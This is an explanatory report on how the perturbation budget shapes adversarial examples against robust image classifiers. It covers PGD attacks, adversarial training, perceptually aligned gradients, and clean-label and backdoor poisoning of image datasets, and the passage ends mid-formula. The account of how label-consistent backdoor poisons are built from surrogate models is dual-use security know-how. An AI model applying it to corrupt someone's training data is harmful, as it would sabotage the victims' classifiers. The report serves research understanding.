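# How the perturbation budget changes what adversarial examples show on robust classifiers

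## What are perturbation budgets, robust classifiers and clean-label poisons?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit on the size of the change, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "airplane" or "frog". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class they choose, often with only a minimal perturbation. A person typically still sees the original class and may not notice any change.

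The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the limit on the size of the alteration to an image, and the experimenter picks it. On a standard classifier, which is trained only on unaltered images, the alteration looks like noise whatever the budget. A robust classifier is trained to keep its prediction under bounded worst-case changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a large budget on robust classifiers yields pictures people can often take for another class. The budget also matters when attackers slip altered images into someone else's training data, because an airplane that has started to look like a bird is a different kind of bad training example from an airplane with invisible noise on it.

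### The ε-ball and its units

For an image x with correct label y, a classifier with parameters θ has a loss L(x, y, θ), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to y. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the adversarial example as the image with the highest loss within reach:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

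The candidates x' are all images within distance ε of x, which form the ε-ball around x. Because the formula includes no target class, it describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand and lowers the loss for that class instead. Either way, the perturbation tends to move the image toward a particular class, called the adversarial class.

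The norm (the p in the formula) defines how the distance limited by ε is measured. Nearly all work on this subject uses the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets every value change by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits this length but lets the attacker change some values much more than others. For instance, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 300 could change 100 values by 30 levels each and leave the rest of the image alone, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8 would forbid.

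Units can be confusing because some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Dividing a budget on the first scale by 255 converts it to the second, for both norms. The average change that an ℓ2 budget allows per value also depends on how many values the image has. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If a perturbation uses its whole ℓ2 budget, the root-mean-square change per value is the budget divided by √3,072, about 55.4. The budgets below come from *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2018), the manuscript that preceded the 2019 paper.

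| Norm | Budget, 0–255 scale | Budget, 0–1 scale | Largest root-mean-square change per value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 300 | 1.18 | 5.4 |
| ℓ2 | 600 | 2.35 | 10.8 |
| ℓ2 | 1200 | 4.7 | 21.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 8 | 0.031 | 8 |
| ℓ∞ | 16 | 0.063 | 16 |
| ℓ∞ | 32 | 0.125 | 32 |

So an ℓ2 budget of 300 permits a smaller average change than an ℓ∞ budget of 8. ℓ2 budgets for images of different sizes can't be compared directly either. Tsipras and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs (both on the 0–1 scale). At the usual ImageNet size of 224×224 pixels, a budget of 40 comes to about 26 levels per value, which is close to the 21.7 levels on CIFAR-10 even though the raw budget is more than eight times as large.

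### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can check every image in the ε-ball, so attackers search it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool for both attack and training. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside the ε-ball.
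2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. (Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed.) The gradient gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, cut the difference back to ε.
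5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with sgn for the sign and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where S is the set of allowed perturbations. Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and there it stays, because each further step to 130 gets cut back. For an ℓ2 budget the attacker normally scales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the entire perturbation until its length is ε. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, since the method amounts to gradient descent on the negative of the loss. Its one-step ancestor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), spends the whole budget in a single move of size ε.

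PGD finds a point of high loss in the ball but cannot guarantee that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the conjecture but well short of a proof. Measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps, all at an ε of 8. Evaluations now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, which *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the most reliable evaluation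 to date.

### Adversarial training and the two budgets

Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y, \theta)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack from the previous section, where δ is the perturbation. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images that the attack finds. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images under their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues justified this update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the whole problem. They noted that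 the theorem's assumptions fail in practice, because real networks are not smooth and PGD only approximates the inner maximum. They relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network at larger budgets with FGSM instead of PGD, it overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input.

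NIST lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion attacks (attacks on a finished model at the time of use), alongside randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of matching architecture and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust models scored between 82% and 94% on clean images and between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack.

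The literature uses ε for two different budgets. The training budget is the ε in the min-max problem used to train the robust classifier. The attack budget is the ε used later to attack the trained classifier, and it can be larger or smaller than the training budget. A classifier can therefore be robust at one attack budget but not at a larger one. Mądry and colleagues trained at one ε and then attacked over a range. Accuracy was at least as high at smaller attack budgets as at the training budget. For their network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack budget exceeded the training budget.

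A large-budget adversarial example is one made with an ε well above the training budget, where the classifier's training gives no assurance about its behaviour. The gap between the two budgets can be very wide. For CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 and made their large-budget images at 4.7, about fifteen times as much. Under ℓ∞, they trained at 4/255 and made the images at 0.125, about eight times as much. In one of their settings, however, MNIST under ℓ∞, both budgets were 0.3.

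Even the lowest budgets in Turner and colleagues' series match or exceed those used in benchmarks. Their lowest ℓ2 budget, 300, is 1.18 on the 0–1 scale, which is more than twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that *VanillaBench* uses for CIFAR-10 and nearly four times the training budget of Tsipras and colleagues. The lowest ℓ∞ budget in Turner and colleagues' series, 8, equals the usual benchmark value.

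### Data poisoning

The attacks described so far target a model that has already been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. This is possible because large datasets are expensive to collect, so developers take images from sources they cannot vouch for. Attackers who poison an image classifier's training data have three main aims.

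The oldest aim is to lower the victim model's overall accuracy on clean data, and a poison with this aim is called an availability poison. Turner and colleagues considered such attacks a limited threat, because a developer who tests the model on held-out images will see the poor accuracy and probably won't deploy it.

A targeted poisoning attack tries to make a model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without changing the rest of its behaviour. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) controlled the classification of a specific test image with one poisoned training image when the victim adapted an existing network, and with about 50 when the victim trained the full network. *MetaPoison* (2020) later poisoned networks trained from random weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019)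 distinguishes targeted poisoning from evasion and backdoor attacks by the fact that the attacker does not modify the test image. The drawback for the attacker is having to choose the target inputs in advance.

A backdoor attack removes that drawback. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square in the corner of the image, and a target label. A model trained on the poisoned data behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then it returns the target label for almost any picture. In the original version of the attack, from 2017, the attacker stamps the trigger on randomly chosen training images and relabels them all with the target label. This works well, but it leaves frogs and trucks labelled "airplane" in the dataset for anyone to find. (The 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy also has a fourth heading, model poisoning. There the attacker tampers with the model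 itself, and perturbation budgets for images do not come into it.)

A clean-label poison is an altered training image that still appears correctly labelled to a person. These poisons attract interest because mislabelled images are easy to spot. The term has at least three meanings. Shafahi and colleagues used it to mean that the attacker needs no control over the labelling. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a recent survey, uses it in its formal notation to mean that the poisoned image keeps its original label. Turner and colleagues require that the image and its label agree in the eyes of a human inspector, which they call label-consistency. The three meanings coincide when the budget is small. With a large budget, an attacker can leave the label "airplane" unchanged but perturb the picture until a person would call it a bird.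 The definition used here follows Turner and colleagues because, of the three, only theirs excludes that image, which makes it the useful one wherever the budget varies.

An attacker who uses adversarial examples as poisons must make them before the victim's model exists. The attacker therefore computes the perturbations on a surrogate model, a separate network that is already trained, and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others as well. The surrogate may be a standard or a robust classifier, and the finding of Tsipras and colleagues implies that this choice affects what a large-budget poison looks like. Like adversarial training, this attack puts perturbed images into the training data under their correct labels. However, adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against the current network at every step, while the poisons stay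 fixed.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which images the total includes. Abbasi and colleagues divide by the whole training set, while Turner and colleagues mostly divide by the number of images in one class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, so a rate of 6% in Turner and colleagues' main experiments means 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole set. Their appendix on the original backdoor attack divides by the whole set instead, so 75 altered images are 1.5% in the main experiments but 0.15% in the appendix.

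Papers also define attack success rate differently. Turner and colleagues count only test images from outside the target class and report the share that receives the target label once the trigger is added. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey includes all test images. With ten equally sized classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score close to 10% on that formula, because it correctly labels the images that already belong to the target class.

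The term "target class" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. In writing on evasion, including NIST's, it is the wrong class toward which an attacker pushes an image. In writing on backdoors, it is the class whose label the trigger should produce. Both papers by Turner and colleagues use it in both senses. They describe poisoning only images from the target class, and elsewhere they describe perturbations that resemble the target class when ε is large. Suppose the trigger should produce "airplane". The attacker perturbs airplane images so that they drift toward another class, such as "bird", then adds the trigger and leaves the label alone. "Airplane" is the target label and "bird" is the adversarial class. A reader who applies the backdoor sense to the remark about large ε will conclude that the perturbation makes airplanes look more like airplanes, when it makes them look less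 like airplanes.

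## What do adversarial examples look like as the budget grows?

Tsipras and colleagues wanted to see which parts of an image a classifier relies on. PGD changes the pixel values that affect the loss most, so an adversarial example roughly shows what the classifier responds to. At ordinary budgets the change is too faint to see, so they raised ε until it became visible.

### The large-budget experiment

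The experiments used three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The last merges similar ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", because adversarial training on the full dataset was difficult and required a lot of computation. Each dataset had a standard network, a network trained to be robust under ℓ∞ and a network trained to be robust under ℓ2. The MNIST networks were small convolutional networks. The others were residual networks (ResNets), which are deeper convolutional networks, with 50 layers for Restricted ImageNet.

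Tsipras and colleagues ran untargeted PGD starting from a test image. They used the same budget for all three networks for a dataset, so differences between the resulting pictures come from the networks and not from the amount of change allowed. They did not report the number of PGD steps.

The table gives their budgets on the 0–1 scale. The last two columns convert each budget into levels per value, as in the earlier table for CIFAR-10.

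| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Attack budget | Ratio | Training budget in levels | Attack budget in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 14 | 36 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 | 1.4 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.7 | 26 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 | 1.3 | 64 |

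The ratios run from 1 to 50, but the attack budgets in levels differ by less than a factor of four. Most of the spread in the ratios comes from the training budgets, which are tiny for photographs and large for handwritten digits. The two budgets are equal for MNIST under ℓ∞ because a training budget of 0.3 already lets every pixel move by almost a third of the range from black to white, which is enough to make a visible change.

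Adversarial examples made against the standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original images, while Tsipras and colleagues wrote that people could often mistake those made against the robust networks for images of another class. The difference appeared for both norms and on all three datasets.

The evidence for this is a set of example images. Tsipras and colleagues did not ask people to name the class of each image or count how many images changed convincingly, so they give no figure for "often". (Experiments with human participants are covered later, in the discussion of when the correct label changes.) The contrast with standard networks is so stark in the published examples that a formal test would probably not reverse it. A test would be more useful for the harder question of how reliably a given budget produces a convincing member of another class.

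On the robust networks, following the gradient for a long distance eventually produced images of other classes, which Tsipras and colleagues took as further evidence that the robustness is real. Some defences only seem to work, because they leave the classifier with gradients that are useless to an attacker, and PGD then fails even though adversarial examples are close by. If adversarial training worked this way, following the gradient that far should not produce images of another class.

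### Below, just above and far above the training budget

Robust classifiers have adversarial examples even within the training budget. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for both training and attack, the robust network of Tsipras and colleagues had an accuracy of 86.5% on clean images and 57.8% under attack. Their standard network had 92.2% on clean images and 0.08% under attack. The attack changes each color value by at most 4 on a 0–255 scale, so the adversarial images for both networks look nearly the same as the originals to a person.

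The two kinds of network already differ at this scale, however. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient at the unaltered image, which is the direction of PGD's first step, and rescaled it to make it visible. The gradient followed edges and other features that matter to people in the robust networks, but had no coherent pattern in the standard ones. A larger budget therefore makes visible a difference that exists before the attacker changes the image. The features of a new class probably take many steps to appear, though, because the first gradient mostly traces the object already in the picture.

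A robust classifier's accuracy falls quickly just above its training budget. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 60.8% at that budget to 18.8% at a budget of 1.0. The accuracy of a second network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, fell from 37.6% at that budget to 8.0% at 16/255.

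An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 comes to 4.6 levels per value, about a fifth of what Tsipras and colleagues needed for their pictures. So over some range of budgets, an attacker can probably fool a robust classifier on most images while the images still look like their original class. The claim that adversarial examples for robust models look like another class would not hold in that range. This range also matters most for security, because the classifier is wrong and a person would not notice why.

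The other class becomes visible when the perturbation budget is far above the training budget. For photographs, Tsipras and colleagues used budgets 8 to 50 times as large as the training budget. They said that perturbations this large can change an image's true class, so it would be impossible to train a classifier to resist them.

They also showed what lies between the two ends. They took an original image x and its large-budget adversarial example, and blended them in varying proportions:

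$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_{\text{adv}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The blended images passed smoothly from one class to the other, and the intermediate ones looked plausible. Before this, smooth transitions between classes had mostly required generative models, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that the resemblance to GANs arises because GANs and adversarial training both solve a min-max problem, but they left this for others to test.

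The perturbation in the blended image x_λ is λ times the full perturbation, so if the attack used its whole budget ε, x_λ lies at distance λε from the original. Under ℓ2, the sequence exceeds the training budget once λ passes 0.067 for CIFAR-10 and 0.025 for Restricted ImageNet. Nearly all of the visible transition happens outside the region that the classifier trained on. The sequence is not quite the same as a series of attacks with growing budgets, because an attacker with a small budget would search for the best small perturbation, which need not be a scaled-down version of the best large one.

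### Robust classifiers without adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues knew of two results suggesting that the effect may also occur without adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez had penalised large input gradients during training and found that targeted adversarial examples for digits and characters resembled the target class. Goodfellow had seen the same on MNIST with radial basis function networks, an older type of classifier, using ordinary training.

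A direct test came from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for input gradients that, when followed, change an image in ways people recognise as features of a class. They looked for such gradients in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, a method that needs no adversarial examples. Smoothing takes a base network f and averages its output over many noisy copies of the input:

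$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

Here η is Gaussian noise, and σ sets its strength. If the smoothed network gives its top class the score p₁ and the runner-up p₂, its prediction provably stays the same for every ℓ2 perturbation up to the length

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This radius plays roughly the part that the training budget plays in adversarial training. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, it is 1.16. Kaur and colleagues attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 40, about 34 times as much and the same budget that Tsipras and colleagues had used on Restricted ImageNet.

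Their base network was a 50-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise added to the images. They ran 300 PGD steps of length 0.7 and estimated the gradient at each step from 20 noisy copies of the image. The attack was targeted, and they chose many of the starting images and target classes at random. Targeting makes the test stricter because the example has to look like a class the experimenter named beforehand, rather than any class a viewer might find in it.

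The adversarial examples resembled their target classes for both the smoothed network and an adversarially trained network that Kaur and colleagues attacked for comparison. The examples for a standard network did not show coherent features of the target class, even though the attack on it used PGD steps four times as long. As in the work of Tsipras and colleagues, the evidence is a set of images judged by eye.

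Kaur and colleagues then varied the strength of the noise, σ. More noise makes a smoothed network more robust and less accurate. PGD tended to produce one coherent object of the target class with σ = 1, and to scatter features of that class across the image with σ = 0.25. So even at a fixed attack budget, adversarial examples can range from scattered features of another class to a whole object, depending on how the classifier was made robust.

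More robustness did not always give better images. Kaur and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained base network, and the images looked about as good as before, even though adversarial training was known to greatly raise the provable accuracy of smoothed networks. The attacker's choices also affected image quality. Raising the raw score of the target class gave more convincing images than lowering the usual cross-entropy loss. Using one noisy copy per gradient gave slightly less developed images than using 20, and using more than 20 made little difference. Two papers can therefore report the same budget on similar classifiers but show images of different quality.

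### Very small training budgets

If the effect comes with robustness, it might need a fairly robust classifier. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at each of four ℓ∞ budgets, starting at 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. They measured each network's accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, then made adversarial examples for it at the larger budget of 32/255.

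| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Large attack budget ÷ training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.01% | 0.00% | – |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 32 |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% | 16 |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% | 8 |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% | 4 |

The network trained at 1/255 is as accurate on clean images as the standard one and has almost no robustness at the usual benchmark budget of 8/255. The robust accuracies were measured with ten PGD steps, a fairly weak attack, so the true values are probably lower. Yet the large-budget attack often produced images that resembled another class on all four adversarially trained networks, while it produced random noise on the standard network. In the published examples, a cat turns into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car. Aggarwal and colleagues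 also reported the effect on Restricted ImageNet, for a ResNet trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

A classifier described as robust here can fail a standard robustness benchmark and still have adversarial examples that look like other classes at a large budget. An attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate model with state-of-the-art robustness to produce such perturbations, and a developer who sees them cannot conclude that the classifier behind them was hard to fool. The results cover ratios of attack budget to training budget from 4 to 32, all at the same attack budget, which suggests that the absolute size of the perturbation matters more than this ratio. Aggarwal and colleagues did not rank the four networks by how convincing their images were, so a gradual effect like the one Kaur and colleagues saw with σ could be present here too.

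### Vision transformers and CLIP

All the networks so far, apart from Goodfellow's, process images mainly through convolutions, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Many newer systems instead use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others.

Ganz and colleagues tested both types on CIFAR-10. They noted that nobody had a quantitative measure of perceptual alignment, so they ran targeted attacks with large budgets and judged the images by eye. After adversarial training, the ResNet showed alignment clearly and the transformer showed it less well. With ℓ2 training, the transformer was also less accurate, reaching 72.8% on clean images and 43.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, compared with 86.8% and 60.8% for the ResNet.

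The architecture itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Ganz and colleagues also trained a transformer without any perturbed images, by penalising it when its input gradients pointed away from reference gradients. These came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. This transformer scored 85.8% on clean images and 61.0% under the same attack, and its large-budget examples showed the target classes better. Giving the penalty more weight made the images look more like their target classes and raised robust accuracy. The poor result for adversarial training probably reflects the difficulty of training a transformer from scratch on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

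CLIP is a larger model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Its image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and captions into vectors, so that a picture lands close to captions that describe it. *CLIPAG* (2023) fine-tuned the image encoder with adversarial training. Before fine-tuning, the gradients that should move an image toward a given text looked meaningless, but afterward they matched the text better.

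Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned several CLIP encoders at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, including transformers and the modern convolutional design ConvNeXt. In one experiment, they changed a plain grey image until its vector matched that of a chosen photograph. The result showed recognisable content from the photograph when they used a robust encoder, but was noise when they used the ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues found the same contrast, but the model here is much larger and has no fixed list of classes. Because the optimisation starts from grey and not from a photograph of something else, we cannot infer from it how large a budget would turn one object into another.

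Croce and colleagues also compared their encoders with human judgements on a different task, in which people saw a reference image and two alternatives and picked the alternative more similar to the reference. Without any training on this task, the ordinary ConvNeXt encoder agreed with the human choice 87.2% of the time, and its two robust versions agreed 90.6% and 92.3% of the time. Robust training raised the transformer encoders' agreement by between 5 and 8 points. This closer match with human similarity judgements is consistent with the large-budget pictures, but it does not measure how people would label them.

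The broadest recent evidence concerns gradients alone. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 38 models, including ordinary classifiers, CLIP-like models and large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. For each model and image, the researchers computed one input gradient, reduced the image and gradient to edge maps, and scored how well the maps overlapped. They ranked the models by this score and compared the ranking with one based on PGD attacks. With ten unlabelled images per model, the two rankings agreed on 83.7% of model pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 73.1% for the large vision-language models, but there were only five of them. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values without changing the values reduced agreement substantially, so much of the agreement depends on the gradient's spatial pattern.

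Their score measures some of what the earlier work left unmeasured, and it extends the link between robustness and structured gradients well beyond small convolutional networks. But it measures whether a gradient follows the edges of the object already in the picture, which is what Tsipras and colleagues saw in their gradient plots. A gradient could follow those edges closely and still not lead to a convincing picture of something else after many steps with a large budget.

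## Why do robust models' perturbations show features of another class?

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b, with one weight in w for each pixel value, and returns "bird" for a positive score and "airplane" for a negative one. Adding a perturbation δ to an airplane image changes the score by w·δ. Of all perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the one that raises the score most points along w:

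$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad w^\top \delta^* = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

The budget scales the perturbation without changing its pattern, which depends on the w learned in training. If w looks like noise, a larger budget makes the noise stronger. If w looks like the difference between a bird and an airplane, the perturbation contains bird features at every budget, though they are too faint to see at small budgets.

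*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) includes a lemma on the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes. It also lies along w, and its length is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. If an airplane image has a score of −2 and w has length 4, a budget of 0.5 reaches the boundary. An attacker with a budget of 5 goes ten times as far in the same direction. Nearly all of that perturbation is unnecessary for changing the answer, but it is what makes the pattern in w visible. (Under ℓ∞ the worst perturbation is ε·sgn(w), which keeps the sign of each weight and drops its size. The budget is again only a multiplier.)

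A deep network behaves like a linear classifier only over short distances. Near an image x, its loss is roughly L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ, so for a small budget the gradient at x has the same role as w. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, and its direction may change considerably after many steps. A larger budget can therefore change the content of the perturbation as well as its strength. For example, early steps might blur the edge of a wing and later ones might replace it with a beak. Most of the theory concerns the gradient at a natural image, and researchers know much less about the gradients at later steps.

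### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial classification problem to show why standard and robust training lead to different weights. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1. This report uses d = 10,000 and η = 0.03 as an example.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. A training method that rewards only accuracy will therefore favour the weak features.

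An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each feature by up to ε. The table shows inputs labeled +1 whose strong feature starts at +1, under the worst attack for each classifier.

| Budget ε | Mean of weak features after attack on averaging classifier | Accuracy of averaging classifier | Strong feature after attack on strong-feature classifier | Accuracy of strong-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
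| 0 | 0.03 | 99.87% | 1 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 84.1% | 0.98 | 95% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% | 0.97 | 95% |
| 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.13% | 0.94 | 95% |
| 0.9 | −0.87 | about 0% | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | −1.47 | about 0% | −0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | −1.97 | about 0% | −1 | 0% |

A budget of 0.06 gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, and the averaging classifier fails. The strong-feature classifier stays correct until ε reaches 1. Between 1 and 2, it is wrong, but the strong feature has a value, such as −0.5, that occurs in neither class. At ε = 2, the strong feature has exactly the value of the other class. The range between 1 and 2 resembles the range just above a real robust network's training budget, where the attack succeeds but the picture still doesn't look like anything else.

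The same numbers may also explain why attacks on standard classifiers look like noise at any budget. The averaging classifier gives the strong feature no weight, so the attack never changes it. At ε = 2, the weak features are far outside the range of either class, while the strong feature still has its original value. Someone who judged by the strong feature would see the original class with a lot of added distortion.

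Tsipras and colleagues called the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. A robust feature is a predictive pattern that stays predictive under every perturbation within the budget, and all other predictive patterns are non-robust. The labels depend on the norm as well as the budget, since even the strong feature fails at a budget of 2. By the distance formula above, a typical input lies an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary of the strong-feature classifier and about 3 from that of the averaging classifier (0.03 divided by a weight length of 0.01), so the weak features together are more robust under ℓ2. The toy problem therefore illustrates the mechanism under ℓ∞ but cannot by itself explain why Tsipras and colleagues got similar pictures under both norms.

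They proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust in this problem. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction δ of clean inputs, its accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not raise this limit. The trade-off may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since every accurate classifier for this data has to use the same weak features, and an attack that reverses them fools all of them.

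The model helps explain why, in the earlier experiments, a tiny training budget was enough to give recognisable images at a much larger attack budget. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for weak features with a mean of at least 0.04 when d = 10,000, minimising the adversarial loss gives a linear classifier with 95% accuracy against every budget below 1. A training budget of 0.08 makes the weak features worthless and leaves only the strong one, so the classifier ends up robust at budgets more than ten times as large as any it trained on. Real networks don't have such a margin. The ResNet that Ganz and colleagues trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lost most of its robust accuracy by 1.0, so image features probably range continuously from fragile to sturdy.

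Tsipras and colleagues found some direct evidence in real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by training an ordinary one on only the well-correlated pixels. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

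Their explanation for why robust networks' features look meaningful is that people don't react to small pixel changes, and adversarial training forces the network not to react to them either. This limits which features a robust network can use, but plenty of robust patterns could still look strange to people, so it doesn't explain why the remaining features resemble parts of animals and vehicles.

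### Perturbations on and off the image manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Photographs take up a very small part of the space of possible images. Researchers often model that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) based their explanation of robust networks' gradients on this idea.

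At an image x on the manifold, the tangent space contains the directions that stay on the surface to a first approximation, such as turning a bird's head slightly or darkening the sky. An on-manifold perturbation lies in the tangent space. An off-manifold perturbation is perpendicular to it and leads away from natural images. Srinivas and colleagues defined two ratios for a classifier output f, using random noise u with off-manifold part u_off, and a projection P_x onto the tangent space:

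$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

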